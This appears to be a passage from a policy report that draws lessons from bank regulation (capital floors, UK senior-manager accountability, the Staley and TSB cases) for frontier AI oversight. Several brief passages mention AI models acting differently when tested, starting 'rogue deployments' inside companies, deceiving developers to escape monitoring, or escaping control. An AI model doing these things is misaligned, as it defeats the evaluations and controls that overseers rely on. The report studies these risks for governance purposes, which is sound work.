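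|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| A Meta model, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, time behind the leading US models | About 2 months | About 8 months |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% |

The first two rows fit the case for a floor. METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model, and other researchers found that Meta's tests had missed nearly all of what its model could do. But Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous anyway. Google DeepMind changed its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that these examples are cherry-picked.

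The DeepSeek result points the other way, since the developer made its model look more capable than CAISI did. DeepSeek's scores were not obviously wrong, and CAISI reproduced the one on GPQA Diamond. The gap came largely from the choice of tests, because DeepSeek chose which ones to report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tests the public could not see. A developer wants high scores on tests that help sell the product and low scores on tests that would oblige it to add safeguards, so high reported coding scores are not evidence that it reports hacking ability honestly. Often there is no developer result to compare. Z.ai, for example, reported no hacking or safeguard tests for GLM-5.2.

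Epoch AI's comparison is the best evidence in the developers' favor. None of the eight developers' scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's reruns. But the comparison used one model per developer and one multiple-choice test, on which elicitation matters little, and a sample of that size could easily miss a gap of four or five points. The results suggest that developers rarely invent scores outright, but they don't show much about long hacking tasks, where a tester can fail in many more ways to elicit a model's full ability.

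*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering more than 5,800 models and 635 tests. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The study doesn't establish that developers usually reported the lower scores on dangerous tasks, and much of the divergence may come from ordinary differences in set-up.

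This evidence is weaker than the evidence on banks, where researchers compared banks' estimates with later defaults and found that banks understated risk more if they gained more from doing so. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of whether AI developers test less thoroughly when a model is close to a threshold. The data for one may be accumulating, because OpenAI now reports its own hacking tests of GPT-5.5 alongside tests by CAISI, AISI and the company Irregular. For now, the evidence supports having somebody else repeat the tests, but it doesn't show how big a correction a regulator should make.

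### Floors that don't need a score

A regulator could avoid most of these measurement problems by requiring minimum safeguards whatever the developer finds. A framework published by METR, for instance, sets minimum security at level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, with higher levels for riskier models. The law could also require every frontier developer to monitor its agents and keep a tested way to shut them down. A developer couldn't escape these requirements by testing badly. However, a minimum cheap enough to require for every frontier model will be too low for the most dangerous one. This floor would therefore limit the damage from a bad assessment without correcting the assessment itself.

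Another option is to treat a dangerous ability as present until the developer rules it out. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, which can reduce it by testing better. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept a milder version. They agree that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones.

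Ruling out an ability is easiest with weak models, because a model that can't do the simple steps in an attack almost certainly can't carry out the whole attack. Strong models pass tests of those steps, so the developer needs another argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which is far less evidence than a strict presumption would require.

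But it isn't clear what evidence would be enough to rebut the presumption. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful ability. If that is still true, nobody can rebut a strict presumption for a strong model, and the presumption becomes a high minimum for every frontier developer. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator that wants developers to be able to rebut the presumption would have to say in advance what evidence it will accept, such as failure on specified tasks at a specified budget. That would again require a standard test.

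### Training compute as a backstop

The third crude option is to base the safeguards on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like the leverage ratio for banks, a compute threshold doesn't depend on the firm's own assessment of its risk, so a developer can't lower its compute figure by testing the model with badly chosen questions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against relying on training compute. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly by using more computing power when answering a question, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count.

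Developers and regulators can also disagree about how to count computing power, such as whether to include the power used to generate artificial training data, or how to treat a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. A developer has a reason to choose the answers that keep its model just below the threshold, so the regulator has to audit its training methods. These disagreements are still narrower than one about whether a model is dangerous.

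*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) offers a qualified defence of such thresholds. On GPQA Diamond, models in a lower compute band needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with about ten times as much compute reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many tokens. (The post gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which doesn't match its token counts.) Gains from extra tokens eventually levelled off, so a small model couldn't keep catching up just by using more of them.

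That makes training compute a better guide than its critics suggest, but falling prices weaken this defence of it. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one set of tests fell by a factor of 73 a year. At that rate, the same money would buy 14 times as many tokens after seven or eight months. AISI's results also suggest that hacking is one of the areas where extra tokens keep helping longest.

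A compute threshold works best as a trigger for minimum safeguards and is a poor way to decide that a model below it is safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing. Those rules would cover a big developer's small models, such as o1-mini, but could miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

### Mehta's buffers for AI used inside laboratories

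In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) tries to build the missing measures for models that developers use internally, for research and other work. Companies often use their best models this way well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", though not ones that would be hard to stop.

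Under Mehta's plan, a government clearinghouse would pass reports of dangerous findings to specialist groups that could respond. Three measures would then determine how tightly a developer must control each model. The first is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could do:

**ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach**

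Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry so far. The second measure is Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

**CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence weight × access weight**

A tester's hours count for more if the tester is independent of the developer and can examine the model's internals. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks.

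Mehta's hypothetical Model X used 3 × 10²⁶ operations in training. Multiplying that by its autonomy score of 0.70 and its reach score of 0.15 gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so Mehta uses the top of each estimated range, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. Testers worked 1,680 hours on the model, including 1,200 by the developer's own team. Each of the developer's hours counts as only 0.3 of an hour, and the weighted total for all testers is 588 hours.

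| Measure | Model X | Top-tier threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more | Strictest tier |
| CRTH | 588 hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The developer must therefore isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from writing to a software system that feeds into products, freeze the number of users, and pay for an independent evaluation.

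Using the top of the range is the best feature of this design. Model X's point estimate is below the threshold for the strictest tier, but the developer's secrecy puts the top of its range above it. Mehta's equivalent of the output floor is a standard table of rules for setting autonomy and reach, and the developer would publish both its own ECAR and the standard one. A percentage floor would at least make arithmetical sense here, because ECAR has a true zero. If a developer claimed an autonomy of 0.30 for Model X, its ECAR would be 1.35 × 10²⁵, and a floor at 72.5% of the standard figure would raise it to 2.28 × 10²⁵.

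The relative scales are a serious flaw, though. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score falls from 0.70 to 0.35 even though Model X hasn't changed. Even the cautious estimate then drops to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model leaves the strictest tier. Banks' risk weights had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when measured risk fell while banks took on more of it. Mehta defends moving the scale with the industry and would tighten controls for all models when abilities rise quickly. That might offset the fall in Model X's score, but an absolute scale would be simpler.

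CRTH measures testing effort but not what the testers found. Model X's developer could close the gap of 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, even if the work was routine. Mehta would discount repeated tests, but someone would have to decide which tests count as repeats. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested could also inflate its ARS.

Mehta concedes that the measures could give false assurance, and says pilots should calibrate them and try to prove them wrong before anyone relies on them. That seems right, because all the thresholds are illustrations and there is no evidence yet that a model with a lower ECAR causes less harm. Publishing the three numbers could still be useful, because outsiders would learn how much access a model has and who has tested it.

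### A capital reserve for misalignment

A more literal copy of the Basel rules would require developers to hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from a model, and the required reserve is 30% of revenue for a poorly understood model and 5% for one that independent testers have examined thoroughly. Better evidence of safety would cut the reserve from $6 billion to $1 billion. If holding the money costs the developer 10% a year, the smaller reserve would save it $500 million a year, which would pay for a lot of safety research.

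Unlike a fine or a lawsuit, the reserve affects the developer before anything goes wrong. It could also compensate victims of an ordinary accident. But capital works for banks because their losses are financial, and $6 billion in an account would not stop a model that has escaped its developer's control. A reserve based on revenue would also be zero for a model that the developer uses only internally or gives away. And the rate depends on a measure of misalignment that nobody has, so developers would compete to produce the one that made their own models look best, and the regulator would need a floor under that measure as well.

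### How developers would respond to a floor

Developers' most obvious complaint would be that the floor is too blunt. A model that scores 40% on a hacking test may be available only to security firms the developer has vetted, and filters meant for the public would make it useless to them. A regulator could apply the floor to the score and let the developer argue for different safeguards against the same danger. This is better than letting the developer dispute the score, because the regulator can inspect an access policy more easily than it can check a claim that its own test overstated the model's hacking ability.

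Tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI introduced the coding test SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it, partly because it had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks in training. In a test of dangerous abilities, contamination would raise scores and so lead to too many safeguards rather than too few. It would be worse if the test omitted a new kind of attack, because a model that is good at that attack would then get a low score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator got stuck with an old test. To avoid this, a law on AI should name the body that chooses the test without specifying the tasks.

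The floor would also change what developers measure. If it covered hacking and biology, a company might move its best testers to those areas and neglect a model's ability to sabotage the company's own research. Even within hacking, the floor would discourage thorough testing. Suppose the rule uses the higher of the developer's score and a public score, and the public score is 40%. A developer that finds 5% or 20% gets the same treatment, while one that works hard and finds 50% may face stricter safeguards. The easiest response is to test as little as the law allows. Mehta's scheme partly remedies this by raising the requirement when a developer tests too little. A regulator could combine the two rules by using the higher score and adding a margin when the developer's own testing falls below a set standard.

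## Personal accountability rules for senior bankers

A bank's shareholders bear most of the cost of a higher capital requirement, and the executives who took the risks may lose very little. Britain's senior-manager rules are meant to make those executives answerable too.

### Why nobody was to blame

In 2012, after traders at several banks had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with ten members from both Houses. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), describes two excuses senior bankers gave for failures under their management. Most said they hadn't known. Those who couldn't claim ignorance said everyone had agreed to the decision. The Commission called this second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

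Suppose a bank expands quickly into property lending and loses billions. The head of lending says the risk department approved the plan. The chief risk officer says the department only advised and a committee decided. The committee relied on both of them, and the board relied on the committee. Each account may be partly true, and a regulator who has to prove one person's fault will struggle to find anyone to charge. After the rescue of the British bank HBOS in 2008, the FSA fined just one of its executives, the head of corporate lending.

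Regulators already vetted people for important posts, but banks did not have to assign them meaningful responsibilities. The Commission thought this gave senior executives a reason not to look too closely at what their staff did, since regulators would not punish them for what they could not see.

The Commission proposed that a named person should remain responsible for each important area, even when others did the work or a board made the decision, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It did not want to abolish committees or stop managers from delegating.

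### How the regime divides responsibility

The government accepted the main proposals, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks on 7 March 2016. The Treasury later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run the regime for banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees banks' safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers and behave in markets.

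| Part of the regime | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Senior managers | A regulator approves the person for a defined function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer |
| Statement of responsibilities | Senior managers | A document sets out what that person is responsible for |
| Prescribed responsibilities | The bank | The bank gives every duty on an official list to a senior manager |
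| Certification | Other staff who could do serious harm | The bank checks every year that they are fit for their jobs |
| Conduct rules | Nearly all staff | Everyone must act with integrity, take due care and be open with regulators, among other duties |

One prescribed responsibility covers the bank's internal stress tests and the accuracy of the data it sends regulators for their own tests, so the regulator knows which manager to ask if that data is wrong. The bank must also map how all its managers' responsibilities fit together, which should reveal any area without a manager in charge. A catch-all function, SMF18, covers executives who head an area but hold no other defined function.

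Senior managers have four extra conduct rules. They must control their area effectively, take reasonable steps to make it comply with regulation, delegate only to suitable people and oversee them, and tell regulators anything a regulator would reasonably expect to hear.

### Reasonable steps and the burden of proof

The Commission wanted to put the burden of proof on the manager in some cases. The regulator would first have to win or settle a case against the bank, then show that the manager's assigned responsibilities were directly relevant. A manager who could not then show that they had taken all reasonable steps could face a fine or a ban.

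Lawyers objected at once. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) argued that the existing system had worked reasonably well for ten years and that boards usually made the key decisions together. It compared reversing the burden of proof to "changing the rules to win the game", because the regulator could then punish people whose guilt it couldn't prove.

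The first objection is weak, given how few senior bankers had faced any penalty after 2008. The fairness objection is stronger, but managers know what they did about a warning and usually have the records, while an investigator has to reconstruct it years later. There is a reasonable case for asking managers to produce that evidence, especially when the penalty is a fine or a ban rather than prison.

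Parliament put the reversed burden of proof into the Banking Reform Act of 2013, but the government abandoned it in October 2015, before it had applied to anyone. The Treasury was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms and considered the reversal disproportionate for them. Managers might also have challenged it under human rights law. The Treasury's concern about smaller firms did not justify dropping the reversal for managers of the biggest banks, since the government could have kept it for banks alone.

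The duty of responsibility replaced an earlier provision in May 2016. Under this duty, the regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant area at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

In a hypothetical case, a bank's sales staff mislead thousands of customers. The manager in charge was warned in March, but there is no record of a response. Under the original plan, the missing records would probably have led to a finding against the manager. Under the present duty, the regulator has to show that the manager did too little. It can still use the missing records as evidence, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

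Whether a manager acted reasonably depends on the size of the business, what they knew or should have known, whom they delegated to, and how they responded to signs of trouble. Regulators are supposed to judge this by the circumstances at the time. A manager whose area fails badly can therefore avoid any penalty if they ran it sensibly.

### Fines on banks, fines on managers, and prison

The authorities can punish a bank and its managers separately, and the evidence they need differs.

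| | Fine on the bank | Sanction under the duty of responsibility | Criminal offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities must prove | The bank broke a rule | The bank broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps | The manager's decision caused the bank to fail, the manager knew of that risk, and the conduct fell far below a reasonable standard |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
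| Who bears the penalty | Mainly shareholders | The manager, because the bank may not pay the fine | The manager |
| Most severe penalty | Unlimited fine or loss of licence | Unlimited fine and a ban | Seven years in prison |

The Commission also proposed the criminal offence, though it knew that convictions would be hard to obtain. It worried too that a possible prosecution might keep the facts of a bank's failure secret until the trial was over. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the offence.

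Regulators had an older way to act against executives, by showing that they were "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach. The FCA used it against the former chief executive and finance chief of Metro Bank, which had published an incorrect figure for its risk-weighted assets because some loans had the wrong risk weight. Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds decisions against Metro Bank’s former CEO and CFO* reports the tribunal's finding that both men knew about the error and that it was material. An executive who has carefully avoided learning about an error is much safer under that test than under the duty of responsibility, which covers what a manager ought to have found out.

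### Jes Staley and Barclays

The regime's first case was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter making allegations, some about him, and he tried to find out who had written it. The regulators decided he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the compliance department's investigation. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but found no lack of integrity.

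According to the FCA, each regulator set a penalty of 10% of his relevant annual income, £917,800 in total. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £642,430, roughly 14% of his implied annual income of about £4.6 million. He kept his job, though Barclays also cut his pay for 2016.

Personnel Today reported that some lawyers thought this lenient. Mondaq's *PRA and FCA fine Barclays CEO James Staley over handling of whistleblowing* complained instead that two regulators had each fined him in full for the same mistake. It also noted that the rule he broke had existed in much the same form before the new regime. The regulators could probably have brought the case without the new regime.

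The second, more serious case concerned a letter that Barclays sent the FCA on 8 October 2019 about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays claimed that the two men were not close and had last been in contact well before Staley joined the bank in December 2015. But according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "most cherished" friends, and they were in touch only days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015.

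Staley did not draft the letter, but he approved it. Financial Reporter's *FCA fines and bans ex-Barclays CEO over Epstein links* reports that the FCA blamed him because nobody else at Barclays knew the full extent of the friendship. The FCA concluded that he had recklessly misled it, and the tribunal agreed. He had breached the rules on integrity and openness that apply to all staff, as well as the senior managers' rule on disclosure.

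The FCA banned Staley from senior posts in the industry and proposed a fine of £1,812,800. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1,107,306.92. Fines depend on income, and the FCA had counted deferred shares that Barclays later refused to give him. Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal moderates the FCA’s enthusiasm for high fines* (2025) explains that the FCA wanted to include any shares he had reasonably expected to receive, while the tribunal looked at what he would actually get. Oddly, a bank's own punishment can therefore reduce the official fine. But Staley still lost the shares, and a tribunal can raise a fine that is too small to deter others.

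The final notice came almost six years after the letter. Both of his cases concerned things he did himself, so regulators didn't need a map of responsibilities to identify him. But the second case shows the value of a personal duty to be honest with regulators, who rely heavily on what firms tell them.

### Carlos Abarca and TSB

The case of Carlos Abarca is much closer to what the Commission had in mind. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and decided to move it off the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, and onto a new platform. SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, would build and run the platform with help from outside suppliers.

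TSB switched over on the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The data moved successfully, but online banking, telephone banking and branches had serious problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out Abarca's part in it.

Abarca held the SMF18 function. His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's technology and the design and management of the migration, and he was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS. After some services moved to the new platform and ran into trouble, he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

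On 5 April SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of four critical suppliers had not yet confirmed that it was ready. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations listed outstanding work. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before the board's decision on 18 April. In a single paragraph he told the board that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers did not include the letter.

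The PRA found that he had relied too much on statements that partly expressed good intentions. Its criticisms indicate fairly well what reasonable steps would have been: a fresh assessment of SABIS after the early problems, evidence that the remaining tests had succeeded, questions about how SABIS had checked its own suppliers, and a fuller account to the board. A senior manager who hands work to a sister company remains responsible for it, and the same presumably applies to work handed to an AI system.

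The PRA did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness. It also acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and that he and TSB had always meant to wait until the platform was ready. It set the penalty at 15% of his annual income:

**15% × £777,356.86 ≈ £116,600, less 30% for settling = £81,620**

TSB paid £48.65 million in fines and £32.7 million in compensation, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The bank's fines were about 600 times the fine for Abarca, its former information head.

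Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the PRA's penalty against Abarca as the first for breaking one of the conduct rules reserved for senior managers. The PRA used the rule that requires senior managers to make their area comply with regulation, rather than the duty of responsibility, but both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what those steps were.

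The case shows that the regime can hold one person responsible for a collective decision. TSB's board decided to migrate, but the PRA could cite Abarca's written duties and the assurance he had given. It is less clear that everyone who deserved a penalty received one. Abarca did not choose the takeover or approve the timetable alone, and regulators looking for an individual to hold responsible may settle for the one with the most technical role.

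### Versions in Australia, Ireland and Hong Kong

Other countries have copied the idea of assigning responsibilities but have chosen different penalties.

| | Main rules | What can happen to an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A regime for banks began in 2018, and a broader one replaced it in 2024. Executives register with regulators and must take reasonable steps in their areas. | Loss of deferred bonus and disqualification, but no fine simply for failing in the duty |
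| Ireland | Conduct standards began in December 2023, and rules assigning responsibilities at banks, insurers and some investment firms began in July 2024. | A fine of up to €1 million and a ban |
| Hong Kong | Since 2017, securities firms have named a manager in charge of each of eight core functions. | Penalties under existing law, with no new duty |

Australia relies most on pay. Banks must normally hold back at least 40% of an executive's bonus for four years, and must reduce it if the executive fails in their duties. This works faster than a British fine because the bank still holds the money, but it depends on the board's willingness to punish a colleague. Irish regulators can act against a person without first proving a case against the firm, which should save time. Hong Kong's version is the cheapest and might achieve a good deal if the main problem was confusion about who was in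 charge. It would do less about managers who knew who was in charge and expected no penalty.

### Evidence that the regime changes behaviour

The PRA reported in its own evaluation, published in December 2020, that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working. The FCA found more mixed results when it reviewed banks in 2019. Senior managers understood their own responsibilities better, but many banks could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business.

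Enforcement figures are hard to interpret. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reported that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022 and predicted more fines within two years. Few followed, and those that did often concerned honesty. The FCA's list of 2025 fines includes Staley's and one of £1,049,500 for Jean-Noel Alba, whose breaches also included acting without integrity and failing to deal openly with the regulator.

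With so few cases, fines alone are unlikely to deter anybody. Suppose a manager earns £1 million a year, and cutting a corner carries a 1% chance of a fine worth 15% of that salary. The expected fine is £1,500, which a slightly bigger bonus would cover. If the regime works, it is probably because managers fear a ban or public disgrace, or because a clear job description makes them more attentive.

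The better evidence that personal liability affects risk is historical. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose their own wealth if a bank failed. New marriage laws protected the property of wives who married after a certain date, so some bankers had less to lose than others. Banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. But bankers without this protection stood to lose much of their family's wealth, whereas Abarca paid about a tenth of one year's income. The study is therefore better evidence for the principle of personal liability than for the British penalties.

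There seems to be no comparably convincing study of how the British regime affected risk-taking or turnover among senior bankers. Studying banks alone would be hard because the rules took effect for all of them on the same day, while other reforms were under way. The later extension to insurers and investment firms gives researchers a better chance, since they could compare firms covered by the rules with similar firms that were not.

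### Few cases, slow approvals and defensive paperwork

The regime's defenders reply that a low number of cases may mean managers are behaving better, and that supervisors use the statements of responsibilities every day to find the right person and get a problem fixed before anyone breaks a rule. That is plausible, but a regime that nobody fears would also produce few cases. The slow pace of enforcement is harder to defend, because long delays weaken the link between a decision and its consequences. Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failure.

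Banks complain more about the wait for approval, because a new executive can't take up a post without it. This complaint now looks out of date. According to the latest figures the FCA gave in April 2026, it decided 99.7% of applications within the legal limit of three months and 94.7% within two. The PRA decided 100% within three months and 98% within two. These figures slightly understate the time taken, because the legal clock stops while the regulators wait for further information. They also leave out the months a bank may spend preparing an application.

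Managers who may have to defend their decisions years later also keep a lot of records. Some banks ask each layer of staff to sign a statement that there are no problems, so that the most senior manager can show these statements if challenged. The Abarca case suggests that this is poor protection, because the PRA criticised Abarca for accepting written assurance from SABIS without investigating further. A record of the manager's questions and the answers is more useful, and a careful manager would probably want one anyway.

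Critics have a stronger case against the yearly certification of other staff. A bank must repeat the check even if nothing about the person or the job has changed, and most of these repetitions seem to achieve little. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SM&CR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) summarises the industry's view that the regime is broadly effective, but that approvals, certification and routine administration are unnecessarily burdensome.

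### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government announced a review of the regime in December 2022. After a call for evidence in 2023, the Treasury and both regulators published proposals on 15 July 2025 and their decisions on 22 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). The Treasury and regulators aim to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable, HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports.

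The first phase of the reforms needed no new law, and most of it took effect on 24 April. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes including those to criminal record checks, references, certification, statements of responsibilities and the SMF18 function. The regulators adopted their proposals largely unchanged, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026).

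One of the more useful changes in the 2025 proposal gives banks more time to replace a senior manager who leaves suddenly. Previously, a stand-in could cover the role for 12 weeks without approval, and the bank had to get a replacement approved within that time. Under the proposal, the bank has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. This removes a deadline that the bank could miss through no fault of its own, but an unapproved person may run an important area for several months.

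The regulators also proposed letting banks send revised statements of responsibilities in batches every six months instead of after each change. This would save some administration, but if a manager takes over an area in February and something goes wrong in April, the regulator may have to rely on the bank's internal records to establish who was in charge. Those records therefore have to be accurate and hard to alter afterwards.

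The second phase is more ambitious and needs legislation. Forvis Mazars expects it to remove the certification rules from primary legislation, including the requirement to repeat the check every year, so regulators can design something lighter (*PS26/6*, 2026). In the King's Speech on 13 May 2026, the government announced a bill aimed at halving the burden. The Treasury also wants to cut the time limit for approvals to two months and let regulators stop requiring advance approval for some senior managers.

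Ending the annual certificate would probably do little harm. Dropping advance approval is riskier, because it is the regulator's one chance to stop an unsuitable person before any damage occurs. Advance approval matters less for a manager moving between similar jobs in the same group than for an outsider taking over a large bank's risk department. Neither phase removes the duty of responsibility, so regulators could still pursue a manager they had never approved if the bank had recorded the manager's responsibilities.

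## Personal accountability in frontier AI companies

Britain makes a named manager responsible for each important area of a bank. California, New York and Illinois, the American states that regulate frontier AI developers, instead put every duty on the company, which also pays any fine.

### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first and has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses much of the same wording but adds a yearly independent audit, which no other state had required, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

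| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine on the company | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
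| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Named individuals | None | Three contacts | Three contacts, and the lead auditor signs the audit |

The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

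The duty to follow the framework lets a state attorney general enforce what was a voluntary promise. But the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine equals about 80 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

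These laws don't require any executive to sign anything, and the attorney general can't fine an executive for failing to supervise. New York and Illinois require each large developer to name three contacts, but the main contact's only duty is to receive official inquiries. Only the lead auditor in Illinois, who works for another company, must certify a result. The Illinois audit must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so an auditor could report that no senior person is really in charge. New York's law expressly allows a developer to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for a disaster.

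California gives stronger rights to employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The California Legislature accepted this reversed burden of proof for retaliation, where the company also holds most of the evidence, although the British government gave one up for bank managers.

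Large developers in California and Illinois must also offer an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This may do more for personal accountability than the contact lists do. Most senior bankers pleaded ignorance before Britain's banking commission, and an executive who received these reports every quarter would find it hard to do the same.

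New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its RAISE Act during negotiations and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general whistleblower law still covers workers there, but they have no channel designed for AI risks.

### How the EU's code divides responsibility

The EU's voluntary code gets closer to the banking model. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles:

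- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and may not also run research or products.
- An internal auditor or outside party checks that the arrangements are adequate.

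The code presumes that a structure with these features is adequate, but a company can choose a different one. Signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money and information, and describe the allocation in the framework they send to the AI Office. They also promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk and not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern with the authorities.

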